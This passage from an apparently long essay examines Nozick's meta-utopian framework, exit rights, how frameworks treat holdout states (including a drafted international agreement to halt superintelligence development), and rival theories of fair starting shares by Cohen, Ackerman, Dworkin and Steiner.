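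A community may also change after people have joined. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling long-standing members to leave. He proposes that newcomers negotiate a contract that compensates them if the community departs from an agreed structure. This would help people who can foresee the change and have the bargaining power to insist on compensation.

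Children have made no such contract. Nozick says they must somehow learn what other communities exist, but recognises that parents may not want them to hear about a sexually permissive community a hundred miles away. Kukathas's *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) adds that communities disagree about when childhood ends, and that parents everywhere shape their children's values before asking for consent. A framework that required real consent from every member would therefore have to set an age at which people can consent and regulate upbringing.

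The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would rather not give any authority that power. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a liberal society as a sea with many islands, each an association that sets its own rules. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that freedom of association matters so much to Kukathas because it lets people live by their beliefs, even if they did not choose those beliefs and have no interest in freedom. An association may enforce its rules on its members, and anyone who will not comply leaves or is excluded.

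Kukathas's 2009 article shows how far this tolerance could go. In a society he calls the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force against a community that has not attacked outsiders. People who escape may find sanctuary, and nobody has to return them. Captives may appoint agents to rescue them, but an agent may not force his way into a community merely because he suspects it holds captives. Some communities might keep slaves or make children inherit debts. The alternative is the Union of Liberty, where only communities based on consent may exist and a single authority decides what counts as consent. That authority might close religious communities such as the Hutterites. Kukathas thinks there is no third way in theory and finds the Federation "arguably preferable". Nozick's framework seems closer to the Union, because a central authority enforces the right to leave, although it otherwise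 lets communities govern themselves.

The main reason to agree with Kukathas is that an authority strong enough to inspect every community could also impose its own idea of a free life on all of them. But without such an authority, people who cannot leave their communities go unprotected. Baccarini and Perhat's *Living According to Conscience* (2021) shares his aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argues that his theory does not do so adequately. Kukathas himself accepts that a right of exit depends on circumstances. According to the summary of his *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), these include the group, the society outside it and the status of the person who wants to leave.

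Exit can also fail when nobody uses force. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association whose members shun one family and any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Each person exercises only an ordinary freedom of association, yet the family cannot in practice escape the group's power. Nozick considered landowners who agree to impose a common rule on everyone living on their land. He thought even boycotts of those who broke ranks were legitimate, but expected such coalitions to collapse because somebody would always be tempted to defect. *Thinking About Groups* argues that an apartheid-like order of this kind could sustain itself. Nozick's prediction would be less reassuring if AI made defectors easy to identify. If a community could guard its borders with machines that never changed sides, Kukathas's Federation would also become more dangerous.

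### Versions for a world with advanced AI

*Personal Universes* (2019) proposes something close to Nozick's model. It would give each person a separate simulated world, so that one AI system would not have to satisfy many people with conflicting values. A "singleton", a single power without rivals, would protect the hardware. These worlds would not have to share rivers, and moving between them could be easy. But they would still need electricity and computing power, which somebody would have to divide up, and whoever controlled the hardware could switch off any world. If the simulated inhabitants had experiences of their own, founders would also have to decide whether to let them leave, as inhabitants can in Nozick's model.

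Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) applies the framework to competition between cultures after AGI, using two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas can move between communities. Combining them gives four possible futures.

| | Movement is hard | Movement is easy |
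|---|---|---|
| **Communities keep their cultures** | Closed communities trap their members | Many distinct communities, which people can join and leave |
| **Communities lose their cultures** | Stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | One culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye wants many distinct communities with easy movement between them, but this combination may be hard to maintain. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of the article, points out that the border controls and information filters that protect a culture from takeover also trap its members. Aggarwal says it is an open empirical question whether communities could block hostile influence without blocking everything else. The article offers a typology but no data that might answer it.

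The article's remedies go well beyond Nozick's. Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation to guarantee freedom of exit and entry, and a way to found new communities, which is needed because existing states own nearly all the land. The right of entry alone is a large addition, because Nozick's communities may turn applicants away. The federation would also restrain cultures that try to expand. If methods of spreading ideas outpaced defences against them, it would have to exclude such cultures or perhaps even eliminate them. It might also use non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. Ramsahoye says this world requires only minimal agreement on sovereignty and non-interference, but the federation would need detailed views about which cultures were dangerous.

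Ramsahoye also warns that states might one day manufacture members who want to stay, a danger Nozick excluded from his model by stipulation. Bader shows that the argument of Part III provides no similar safeguard in the real world. A community could become stable by brainwashing or even killing its discontented members, because stability depends only on what the people now alive currently want. Nozick would condemn both, but he would have to rely on the rights he defends in Parts I and II.

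### What founders would be adopting

Nozick states some of the framework's commitments openly. The framework should be "fixed as voluntary", communities may not conquer one another, and the state may not make rich communities support poor ones. He admits that this will not satisfy "imperialistic" utopians, who want to force everyone into one pattern of life. Bader defends this restriction on imperialists, arguing that they may still live by their own rules among themselves. He adds that everyone can in principle have the community they want for themselves, whereas people who want to control how others live cannot all get their way. Even so, Bader accepts that any overarching system imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different system.

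The framework also makes implicit commitments. Paying people what they contribute assumes that they already own what they bring. Someone who joins with an inherited mine will receive much more than someone who brings only her labour, and Part III does not address whether the inheritance was fair. Nozick explains how people come to own things in Part II, so founders who adopted only the framework would still need some account of ownership on the first day.

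The framework leaves open how people live within their communities. They may practise any religion or none, hold property privately or in common, or do without electricity, like the Amish in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*. Founders can defer these questions as long as people who try one answer can realistically move to a community with another. The rules on exit are therefore hard to postpone, although Nozick leaves many of them unspecified. As soon as a member tries to leave with an unpaid debt, or a fifteen-year-old asks to go, somebody will have to decide whether the community can stop them.

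Nozick gives the right to leave to every "rational" creature, meaning any being with the properties that give humans their full rights, but he declines to say what those properties are. That gap mattered less when nearly everyone who might ask to leave was human. If a community ran thousands of digital minds, the authority would have to decide whether they were members who could leave or equipment the community owned.

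## People and states that refuse to join

Nozick's framework lets people leave one community for another, but every community answers to the same central authority. Some people will object to that authority, and if the framework is international, some states will refuse to sign it. Founders can leave these holdouts alone, exclude them from the framework's benefits, or bind them to its rules, with or without compensation. If the founders don't choose, the members will have to decide whether to tolerate or stop a holdout who does something they have forbidden one another to do.

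### What each rule costs

Suppose ten states are considering a framework that limits dangerous weapons. A state that joins gives up weapons worth 10 to it, and this makes each of the ten states, including itself, safer by an amount worth 2. If all ten join, each gets 20 in safety and gives up 10, so together they have a net gain of 100.

If one state stays out, the other nine each get 18 in safety and give up 10. The holdout also gets 18 but gives up nothing.

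| Treatment of the holdout | Holdout's gain | Gain of each other state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 18 | 8 | 90 |
| Exclude it from the benefits | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| Bind it and compensate it | 18 | about 9.1 | 100 |
| Bind it without compensation | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A framework that claims to rest on consent is most consistent if it leaves the holdout alone, because its rules then bind only the states that accepted them. But the holdout does better by refusing than by joining, and the other nine states have the same incentive to refuse. If five of the ten stay out, the five that join gain nothing.

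Exclusion removes the temptation to stay out, because a state that gets nothing outside would rather join and gain 10. Members can withhold trade or medicines from outsiders, but usually not safety, since a world with fewer weapons is safer for everyone. Exclusion can also amount to a threat, and a signature obtained under threat is weaker evidence of consent.

If the members force the holdout to join, it gains 10, which is 8 less than it would have had outside. Paying it 8 costs the others less than one each. But if the founders instead compare its position with a world that has no framework, the holdout is 10 better off and they owe it nothing. A promise to compensate holdouts is therefore incomplete until the founders specify the baseline for measuring the loss.

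Binding the holdout looks attractive in the table partly because the founders know how much it would lose by joining. If the framework banned something central to the holdout's religion, so that it would lose 25 by joining, binding it would leave it 5 worse off than with no framework. The total gain would be 85, less than the 90 from leaving it alone. The founders can't tell the two cases apart from the refusal alone, because a state that would lose only 10 has good reason to say it would lose 25.

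### Requiring everyone's consent

The founders could instead have the framework take effect only when all ten states have signed. No state could then keep its own weapons while benefiting from the others' restraint, and no state would live under rules it had rejected. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined the difficulty with such rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter available on Econlib as *The Costs of Decision-Making*. When an agreement requires everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth as much as the group's entire gains from the agreement.

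In the example, the tenth state could demand payment after the other nine have signed. The nine gain nothing without its signature, so they would be better off paying it anything up to the 90 they stand to gain. Including its own gain of 10, the last state could end up with the whole surplus of 100. But every state would like to sign last. If each insists on ending up with 12, their demands add up to 120 and there is no deal.

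Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational parties would probably agree in the end, because the gains remain available until they do. But first, each party conceals how much it wants the deal and spends time and effort trying to get a larger share of a fixed sum. The time and effort spent rise with the number of parties whose consent is needed, probably at an increasing rate, and might even exceed what the agreement is worth.

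A rule slightly short of unanimity greatly reduces this problem. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of some American towns where a fifth of nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning laws. An owner who refused a developer's reasonable offer might find too few others to block the plan with him and end up with nothing. Similarly, if eight of the ten states could adopt the framework for all of them, the others could outvote a state that demanded 30 for its signature.

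The eight could also abuse this power by keeping their own weapons and making the other two states bear the entire cost of 100, perhaps by disarming far more than planned. The eight would gain 20 each, the two would lose 30 each, and the total gain would still be 100. A veto protects a state from this treatment but also allows it to extort money from the others, and no voting threshold gives the protection without some of the power to extort.

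Buchanan's answer was to require unanimity for the rules but not for every decision made under them. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that people choosing a constitution would know that unanimity on every policy is impractical, so they would agree unanimously on when fewer votes are enough. This is a strong defence of majority decisions among people who agreed to the constitution, but it does not address people who refuse to agree to any constitution that allows such decisions.

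Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any number of people who agree may go ahead, from collective unanimity, under which an action is legitimate only if the whole group authorises it. It argues that Buchanan and Tullock hold the collective view, at least implicitly. In the example, individual unanimity lets nine states form their own framework, while collective unanimity lets the tenth stop them. Founders who say their framework rests on unanimous consent would have to decide which kind they mean.

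### Nozick's independents

Nozick faced the problem in Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he tried to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagines people without a government who hire private protective agencies to defend them. One agency, or a federation of agencies, comes to dominate a territory. A few "independents" refuse to hire it and go on punishing anyone they think has wronged them, including the agency's clients. John Locke had held that nobody may be forced into civil society, so the agency can't simply make them join.

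The agency's clients could ban independents from their land, which would leave holes in the agency's territory. But an independent might still reach the clients with a long-range weapon or a helicopter. The agency could also wait and punish only those independents who turn out to have punished an innocent person, but by then the victim may be dead and impossible to compensate. Nozick therefore allows the agency to act in advance against enforcement methods it finds unreliable or unfair.

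According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sorts outsiders by how dangerous they are. The agency may suppress those who set out to violate rights or are reckless about it, without compensating them. It must leave alone those whose methods are about as reliable as its own. It may stop those in between, whose methods are too risky to tolerate but not risky enough to ban outright, if it compensates them.

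Nozick explains the duty to compensate with the example of an epileptic driver. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and because most people drive, a ban would put him at a serious disadvantage. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should help pay for taxis or a chauffeur. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because this is not a normal part of life. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer they bar only from using his most profitable method, if he has other ways to make a living. Compensation covers a person's disadvantage compared with a normal situation, which may be much less than his loss.

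In practice, the agency would probably compensate the independents with free or cheap protection. Its clients would pay a little more, and everyone in the territory would be protected. Nozick thinks the agency would then be a minimal state.

Nozick argues that a person may have a right to forbid something only on condition that he pays compensation. He therefore calls "too short" the dilemma that the agency either has a right to stop the independents and owes them nothing, or has no such right and should leave them alone. His argument seems plausible for the epileptic driver. It is less convincing for someone who objects that he never agreed to be governed, because a payment can make up for what he lost but doesn't give him back the decision. Nozick himself wrote elsewhere in the book that allowing people to cross others' boundaries for compensation "embodies the use of persons as means".

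Murray Rothbard, the anarchist economist whose arguments had prompted much of Nozick's project, attacked each stage of Nozick's account in Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He pointed out that a fervent anarchist might accept no sum as compensation for the arrival of a state. Nozick could answer that he requires compensation only for disadvantages, not for outrage. But then the agency that has to pay also decides what counts as a disadvantage and how much it is worth.

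Nozick normally wants people to negotiate first, because a price someone has accepted is the best evidence of what is fair. He excuses the agency because it is only preventing harm, so there is no gain to divide. But as the Stanford article points out, if compensation is enough to justify acting without consent, a state may take people's money in exchange for protection worth at least as much. Holdouts would then have to pay taxes too, which Nozick wanted to avoid.

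Nozick was more candid about disagreements over risk. Two groups may each sincerely believe that their own methods are safe and the other's are very dangerous. He thought no procedure was likely to settle this, because they might also disagree about procedures. In his story, the dominant agency's opinion prevails because, although everyone has the same right to resist unreliable methods, only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement against everyone else.

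The duty to compensate still gives founders a reason to keep their bans narrow. If a ban gives the members 50 in extra security but causes a loss of 70 to the people it restrains, the members' gain would not cover the compensation, and they should not impose the ban. Without this duty, founders might impose a ban that does more harm than good, because other people would bear the harm.

### Non-parties in international law

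International law starts from the principle that states are bound by their own consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. A treaty can give an outside state rights more easily, because the Convention presumes that the state agrees until it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also bind outside states as custom if states generally come to follow it as law.

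Article 2(6) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles so far as this is necessary for international peace and security. On one reading, this is consistent with the later Vienna rule, because it instructs the UN and places no obligation on the outsider, though the outsider could still face sanctions. Almost every state has since joined the UN and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so when a state objects to a particular decision, the Council can now usually bind it on the basis of its earlier consent to the Charter. This resembles Buchanan's arrangement, except that only the five permanent members can veto decisions.

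A treaty can also do great harm to outsiders without claiming to bind them. In 1494, the year after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Spain could claim non-Christian lands to the west of it and Portugal those to the east. They did not consult the people who lived there, and neither government had a usable map of what it was dividing. The treaty bound only Spain and Portugal, which had to stay out of each other's half, but this let each conquer its own half without interference from the other. Two leading AI powers could affect third countries in much the same way by promising not to interfere in each other's sphere.

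### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Most minimal frameworks exist only in outline, but one with a narrow purpose has a full draft text. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

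The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Members would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries without global enforcement.

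The draft bars non-parties from owning or operating AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Parties would refuse almost all sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could end this too if necessary. They describe access to chips and security benefits as incentives to join, and would use economic sanctions where these are not enough.

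The draft also encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. If there is credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, a party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A party may not use them to annex territory or change a government, must publish its reasons, and must stop when the threat is over. Other parties agree not to treat such an action as aggression.

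The agreement treats a state that leaves much like one that never joined. A departing state must give a year's notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. North Korea had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was still a UN member, so the Council could rely on its acceptance of the Charter. A state outside the AI agreement would not have accepted anything that authorises a strike on its data centres. The parties can promise not to object to such a strike, but under the Vienna rule that promise does not take away the target's rights.

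The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. This use of the article is contested because the text refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Supporters would have to argue that waiting for the attack makes no sense if nobody would survive it. Nozick's agency makes a similar argument when it refuses to wait until an independent has killed the wrong person.

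Most states that joined the draft agreement would have only limited control over it. Its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could amend the text by consensus of its members. Other parties could only recommend changes. A state that joined would therefore have to accept whatever amendments the Council later adopted, or give up its AI infrastructure and leave. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as more responsive, and expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats.

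### Holdouts that nobody can bind

Sanctions and strikes are mainly useful against weaker states, but the most important holdout might be the country that is ahead in AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join as a choice between an equal agreement and a race. It finds that joining may be better even for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, depending on how much the state values victory and how likely the race is to end in disaster.

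For example, suppose the leading country values an equal agreement at 1, victory at 1.5 and defeat or disaster at 0, and has an 80 per cent chance of winning if no disaster occurs. If the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.9, less than the agreement, so the country should join. If the chance is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 and it should stay out. The countries behind could then offer it better terms. A leading country that knew this would have a reason to play down the risk, just as Buchanan and Tullock's bargainers conceal how much they want a deal.

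*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that a state's incentives to sign may depend heavily on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. It cites nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of what fear of a technology can achieve, because states accepted a degree of outside control that was unprecedented for a voluntary agreement. But a leader that doesn't share the fear can win concessions by holding out, while a weak state that held out for the same reasons might face sanctions. Both methods can get signatures, but the resulting terms will partly reflect who was strong during the talks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar problem within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but people who later expect to gain such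 power will have a reason to resist restrictions against it.

### How far preventing harm can justify force

In the past, holdouts could often outlast the pressure on them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. A coalition with far better AI might be able to watch every data centre on Earth and defeat any weaker army with few losses. If it wrongly judged a holdout to be dangerous, the holdout could not resist long enough for the coalition to give up or fall apart. Resistance has also been one way for governments to learn that a rule was unacceptable, and they would lose that information.

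AI also makes it harder to leave holdouts alone. Scher and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive a few failures, whereas one misaligned superintelligence built anywhere might kill everyone. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* criticises Nozick for assuming territorial boundaries that his argument does not explain, since clients and non-clients could come into conflict over any distance. That gap matters much more when an outsider's computers can threaten people on another continent. If protecting clients justifies control over dangerous outsiders, it could justify control over them everywhere.

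The case for binding a holdout is therefore strongest when the holdout is about to do something that could kill people who never accepted the risk. Refusing to sign doesn't give it a right to endanger them, and most theories of rights that protect holdouts also forbid them to do this. Founders can stop such a project without claiming that the holdout agreed to anything. A framework that did only this would override very little that a reasonable holdout could claim.

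The argument for restricting outsiders weakens when members want to do the dangerous thing themselves. If a coalition built superintelligence while forbidding outsiders to do so, the outsiders could reply that they had not consented to the risk it was creating. This would be Nozick's case of two groups that each consider the other reckless, and the stronger group would prevail whether or not it was right. The draft agreement avoids this problem because its limits also apply to the United States and China.

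Much also depends on how the members describe what a holdout is doing. Nozick admitted that almost any two actions can count as the same or different, since Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun". The draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaches its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model for designing medicines could apparently face a presumption that it was trying to build something that could destroy humanity. This has a practical basis, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But the presumption extends the justification from a known danger to a possible one, which is closer to the case of the epileptic driver than to Russian roulette. If so, the members should compensate the country for the medicines it goes without.

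Members could compensate a state that refuses to join by giving it supervised access to AI systems, much as Nozick's agency gives independents free protection. But the draft uses access to chips as a reason to join, and that reason weakens as members treat outsiders better. To keep both the incentive and the duty to compensate, founders could guarantee outsiders enough medical and scientific help to replace what the ban takes from them, and reserve further benefits for members. They would then have to estimate what a country might have invented with technology that they had stopped it from building.

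Preventing harm may justify inspecting the data centres of a country that refuses to join a framework. It does not justify binding holdouts to the framework's other rules, such as taxing a country to pay for a world parliament, telling it how to raise its children or deciding which asteroids it may mine, unless the mining itself threatens others. Founders who want those rules to apply to everyone need a separate argument, and a state that poses no danger can reasonably ask for that argument before the founders enforce the rules.

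## Theories of fair starting shares, 1980 to 2000

When people or states agree to a framework, its rules on trade and gifts determine how property changes hands, but not who owns what at the start. Suppose two people share an island of 100 acres, and land can change hands only by consent. If each starts with 50 acres, they will trade as equals, but if one starts with 99, the other has little to offer for more land. Both histories follow the consent rule, so founders cannot use it to choose the initial division.

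Nozick's best-known argument about property also leaves open which starting shares are fair. He invites readers to begin with whatever distribution they think just, then imagine a million basketball fans each paying Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, which makes him $250,000 richer. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if the first was just and everyone paid willingly. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to keep restoring the original pattern, but it applies equally to any starting distribution. Nozick's own theory needs a principle for how people first come to own unowned things, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he called that principle a "complicated truth" and never formulated it.

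### Locke's proviso and its baseline

John Locke held that a person can come to own land by working on it if there is "enough, and as good" left for others. This condition, the Lockean proviso, is very strict if it means that others must still be able to claim similar land. Nozick pointed out that if taking the last field wrongs the next person to arrive, then taking the second-last field wronged whoever took the last one, because that person could no longer claim a field without doing wrong. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first field.

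Nozick therefore proposed a weaker version, which looks at people's overall welfare. A landless worker has no complaint if good wages make up for losing the chance to farm. If someone's claim leaves others worse off, the claimant can keep the land but must compensate them. Nozick thought market economies would easily meet this condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this is partly because the comparison is so undemanding. He never stated the baseline exactly, but it seems to be how well off people would have been if natural resources had stayed unowned.

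The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this comparison favours whoever arrives first. Suppose Ann and Ben each gather 10 sacks of grain a year from unowned land. Ann fences off all the land and reorganises the work, which raises the total harvest to 30 sacks. Ben could have organised the work just as well, but because Ann claimed the land first, she keeps 19 sacks and pays him 11.

| What would otherwise have happened | Ben's grain in that case | Effect of Ann's claim on Ben |
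|---|---|---|
| The land stays unowned | 10 | Gains 1 |
| They own it equally and farm it in the new way | 15 | Loses 4 |
| Ben fences it first, on the same terms | 19 | Loses 8 |

Ann satisfies the proviso only on the first comparison. Nozick assumed that the world begins unowned, so that anyone may take a part of it. If people instead own it jointly from the start, Ann needs Ben's permission. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), concluded that even if people fully own themselves, this does not justify very unequal ownership of the world's resources.

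Under joint ownership, Ben could also refuse to let Ann eat anything that grows on the land, so owning herself would be worth little to her. Cohen accepted this drawback but argued that a worker who owns nothing is in much the same position, which is close to Hale's point about wage work.

Others have since changed the condition. The philosopher Eric Mack proposed that owners may not use their property in ways that severely disable other people from using their abilities. Palomino Flores (2020) replies that collective property could also meet this condition, so the condition does not show that property should be private. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* compares each claim with a world without the claimant. A person's claim to her own body deprives nobody of anything they would have had in that world, but her claim to a field may well. The chapter concludes that nobody has yet come to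 own any natural resource. Founders who adopted a rule that nobody may be left worse off could therefore let Ann keep all of the land, half of it or none, depending on the comparison they chose.

### Ackerman's manna

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman tried to derive starting shares from neutrality alone. He imagined settlers whose spaceship reaches an uninhabited planet with a limited supply of "manna", a resource that can serve any purpose. Anyone who wants a share must be able to justify it to the others without claiming to be a better person than any of them or to have a better idea of a good life.

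Ackerman concluded that everyone should start with an equal share. He imagined settlers who must defend their claims to one another in a dialogue. If one settler wants a double share to build a cathedral and another wants to spend her life on the beach, the rules forbid the first to argue that a cathedral is the worthier project. The second can say "I am at least as good as you are", and nobody may contradict her.

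The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this argument in The New York Review of Books in January 1983. The neutrality rule only excludes certain reasons, so it can defeat some arguments for inequality but cannot supply one for equality. The cathedral builder can still believe that his life is better than the sunbather's, as long as he does not claim more because of it. There may also be other reasons to give some people more. For example, a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness, might give extra manna to the most productive settlers without claiming that they are better people.

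Dworkin made the same point about inheritance. In one of Ackerman's dialogues, a settler called Manic builds up a fortune from an equal start and wants to leave it to his son. The son of a settler called Depressive asks why he should not have the equal start that Manic had, and Manic has no answer. Dworkin answered for him that people have a right to dispose of what they have fairly earned. This answer may be wrong, but it does not imply that anybody is superior, so refuting it takes an argument about justice. *Ideology and Truth-Seeking in Liberal Theory* accuses Ackerman of arranging the dialogues so that rival principles would fail.

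Ackerman's neutrality also gave little help to people who later did badly. As Dworkin describes it, Ackerman reasoned that compensating a man who can only dig ditches would mean judging his life worse than other lives, though somebody may think manual labour is the best life of all. Dworkin replied that the ditch digger need only say he would like more money.

This exchange matters for procedural minimalism because a minimal framework is meant to be neutral in much the way Ackerman proposes. If Dworkin is right, founders who use only neutral reasons can rule out some starting divisions but cannot choose among the rest.

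### Dworkin's auction

Manna is convenient because everyone can use it for anything, so equal amounts are clearly equal shares. Real resources differ, and people want different ones. Dworkin proposed a solution in 1981, which Brown's *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (2010) sets out in detail. In Dworkin's example, shipwrecked people on an empty island receive equal numbers of clamshells, which they use to bid for the island's resources. The division is equal if it passes the "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

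For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have 60 clamshells each, and the island has six fields and six fishing spots. Ann and Ben want only fields, and Cara wants only fishing spots. The auctioneer first asks 15 shells for each field and fishing spot. At that price Ann and Ben would buy four fields each, two more than exist, and Cara would leave two fishing spots unsold. The auctioneer raises the price of a field to 20 and lowers the price of a fishing spot to 10, and everything sells.

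| | Buys | Could have bought instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 fields | 6 fishing spots |
| Ben | 3 fields | 6 fishing spots |
| Cara | 6 fishing spots | 3 fields |

Cara has twice as many lots as either of the others, but neither would swap with her. Fields cost more because two people want them, so the price reflects what other people give up for each buyer's share. If the founders had given everyone two fields and two fishing spots, each person would have received things they did not want.

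Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of lecture notes, gives a case in which two different price lists both pass the envy test. Two survivors with 100 shells each bid for a boat, a hut and ten sacks of rice. One would give up eight sacks for the boat and has no use for the hut, and the other would give up eight sacks for the hut and has no use for the boat. If rice costs 10 shells a sack, the boat could cost 60 and the hut 40, or the other way round. Either way everything sells and neither survivor envies the other, but the boat's owner gets four sacks of rice in the first case and six in the second. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that auctions and freedom from envy are not linked by definition, and that an auction produces an envy-free division only under highly idealised conditions.

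The survivors also differ in ability. In Dworkin's example, Adrian can grow far more food than Claude with the same effort. If they divide only the island, Claude will soon envy Adrian's combination of land and talent. But if they also auction people's labour, others will bid heavily for Adrian's time. He might have to spend most of his shells to keep it, and would then have little to live on if he chose to write poetry. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and left talents out of the auction.

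Instead, he imagined the survivors buying insurance against lacking well-paid talents when everyone faces the same risk. This turns "brute" luck, which people did not choose to risk, into "option" luck, which results from a gamble they accepted, according to Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*. A government would then design its taxes and benefits to match the insurance people would have bought on average.

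With a flat premium, a woman who insured for a very high income and turned out to have a film star's talents might have to act full-time just to pay it. Dworkin therefore expected people to prefer premiums that take a rising share of what they actually earn, though payouts would depend on what they could earn. Brown objects that this protects only the talented. Suppose Jane and John both insure at the thirtieth income percentile. Jane could earn at the eightieth, so she can take an easier job, pay a lower premium and still live decently. John could earn exactly the insured amount, so if he works shorter hours he falls below it but gets no payout, because he could have earned the full amount.

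Critics disagree about whether the insurance solves the problem. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) rejects Dworkin's case for leaving talents out of the auction and argues that leaving them out creates an inequality egalitarians cannot justify. In his part of Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams defends insurance against critics who want to remove any envy that remains after luck has taken effect.

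Dworkin did not expect a government to apply his theory exactly. In The New York Review of Books in February 1983, he wrote that differences in wealth should come from people's choices, not from their inherent abilities or luck. He admitted that nobody can discover, even in principle, exactly how much of a person's wealth comes from choices and how much from abilities or luck, and concluded that no programme of redistribution can be perfectly just.

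### Steiner's equal shares of nature

The philosopher Hillel Steiner kept more of Nozick's theory. He agreed that people own themselves, and complained that theories that impose a pattern on holdings "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". But in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) he argued that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, so people who take more than an equal share owe compensation to those who have less.

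Suppose three people live in a world whose natural sites would rent for 90 a year in total, so that each is entitled to 30. One holds a site worth 50 a year and pays 20 into a common fund. Another holds a site worth 40 and pays 10. The third holds nothing and receives 30. All three keep whatever they earn by working, even if the first builds a factory and becomes very rich.

Founders would have to separate the value of a site from the value of what people have done to it. This is hard even for a city plot, whose rent depends on the roads and businesses nearby. An asteroid is worth nothing until somebody develops the means to mine it, and the inventors might claim that they created its value. Steiner also treated genetic information as a natural resource, so parents whose children inherited genes for well-paid abilities would owe something to other parents. He denied that the dead have any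 right to choose their heirs, so adding his version of equal shares of nature to a libertarian framework would abolish inheritance and return estates to the common stock.

Each theory needs answers to some questions before it can produce a division.

| | Who has a claim | What they divide | Whether talent and luck count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Anyone whom an owner's claim would leave worse off | Unowned things, which go to whoever first acquires them | No, unless someone falls below the baseline |
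| Ackerman | Citizens able to take part in the dialogue | Manna | Mostly not after the first division |
| Dworkin | Members of one political community | Outside resources, valued by auction | Yes, through insurance |
| Steiner | Everyone in the world | Unimproved natural resources and genes | Partly, through genes |

In the stories about islands and spaceships, the claimants are the people who are there. Founders of an international framework would have to decide who counts as a claimant, for example whether to give equal shares to people or to states. If they chose states, Luxembourg would receive as much as India. They would also need a rule for newcomers who claim shares after the division.

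### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

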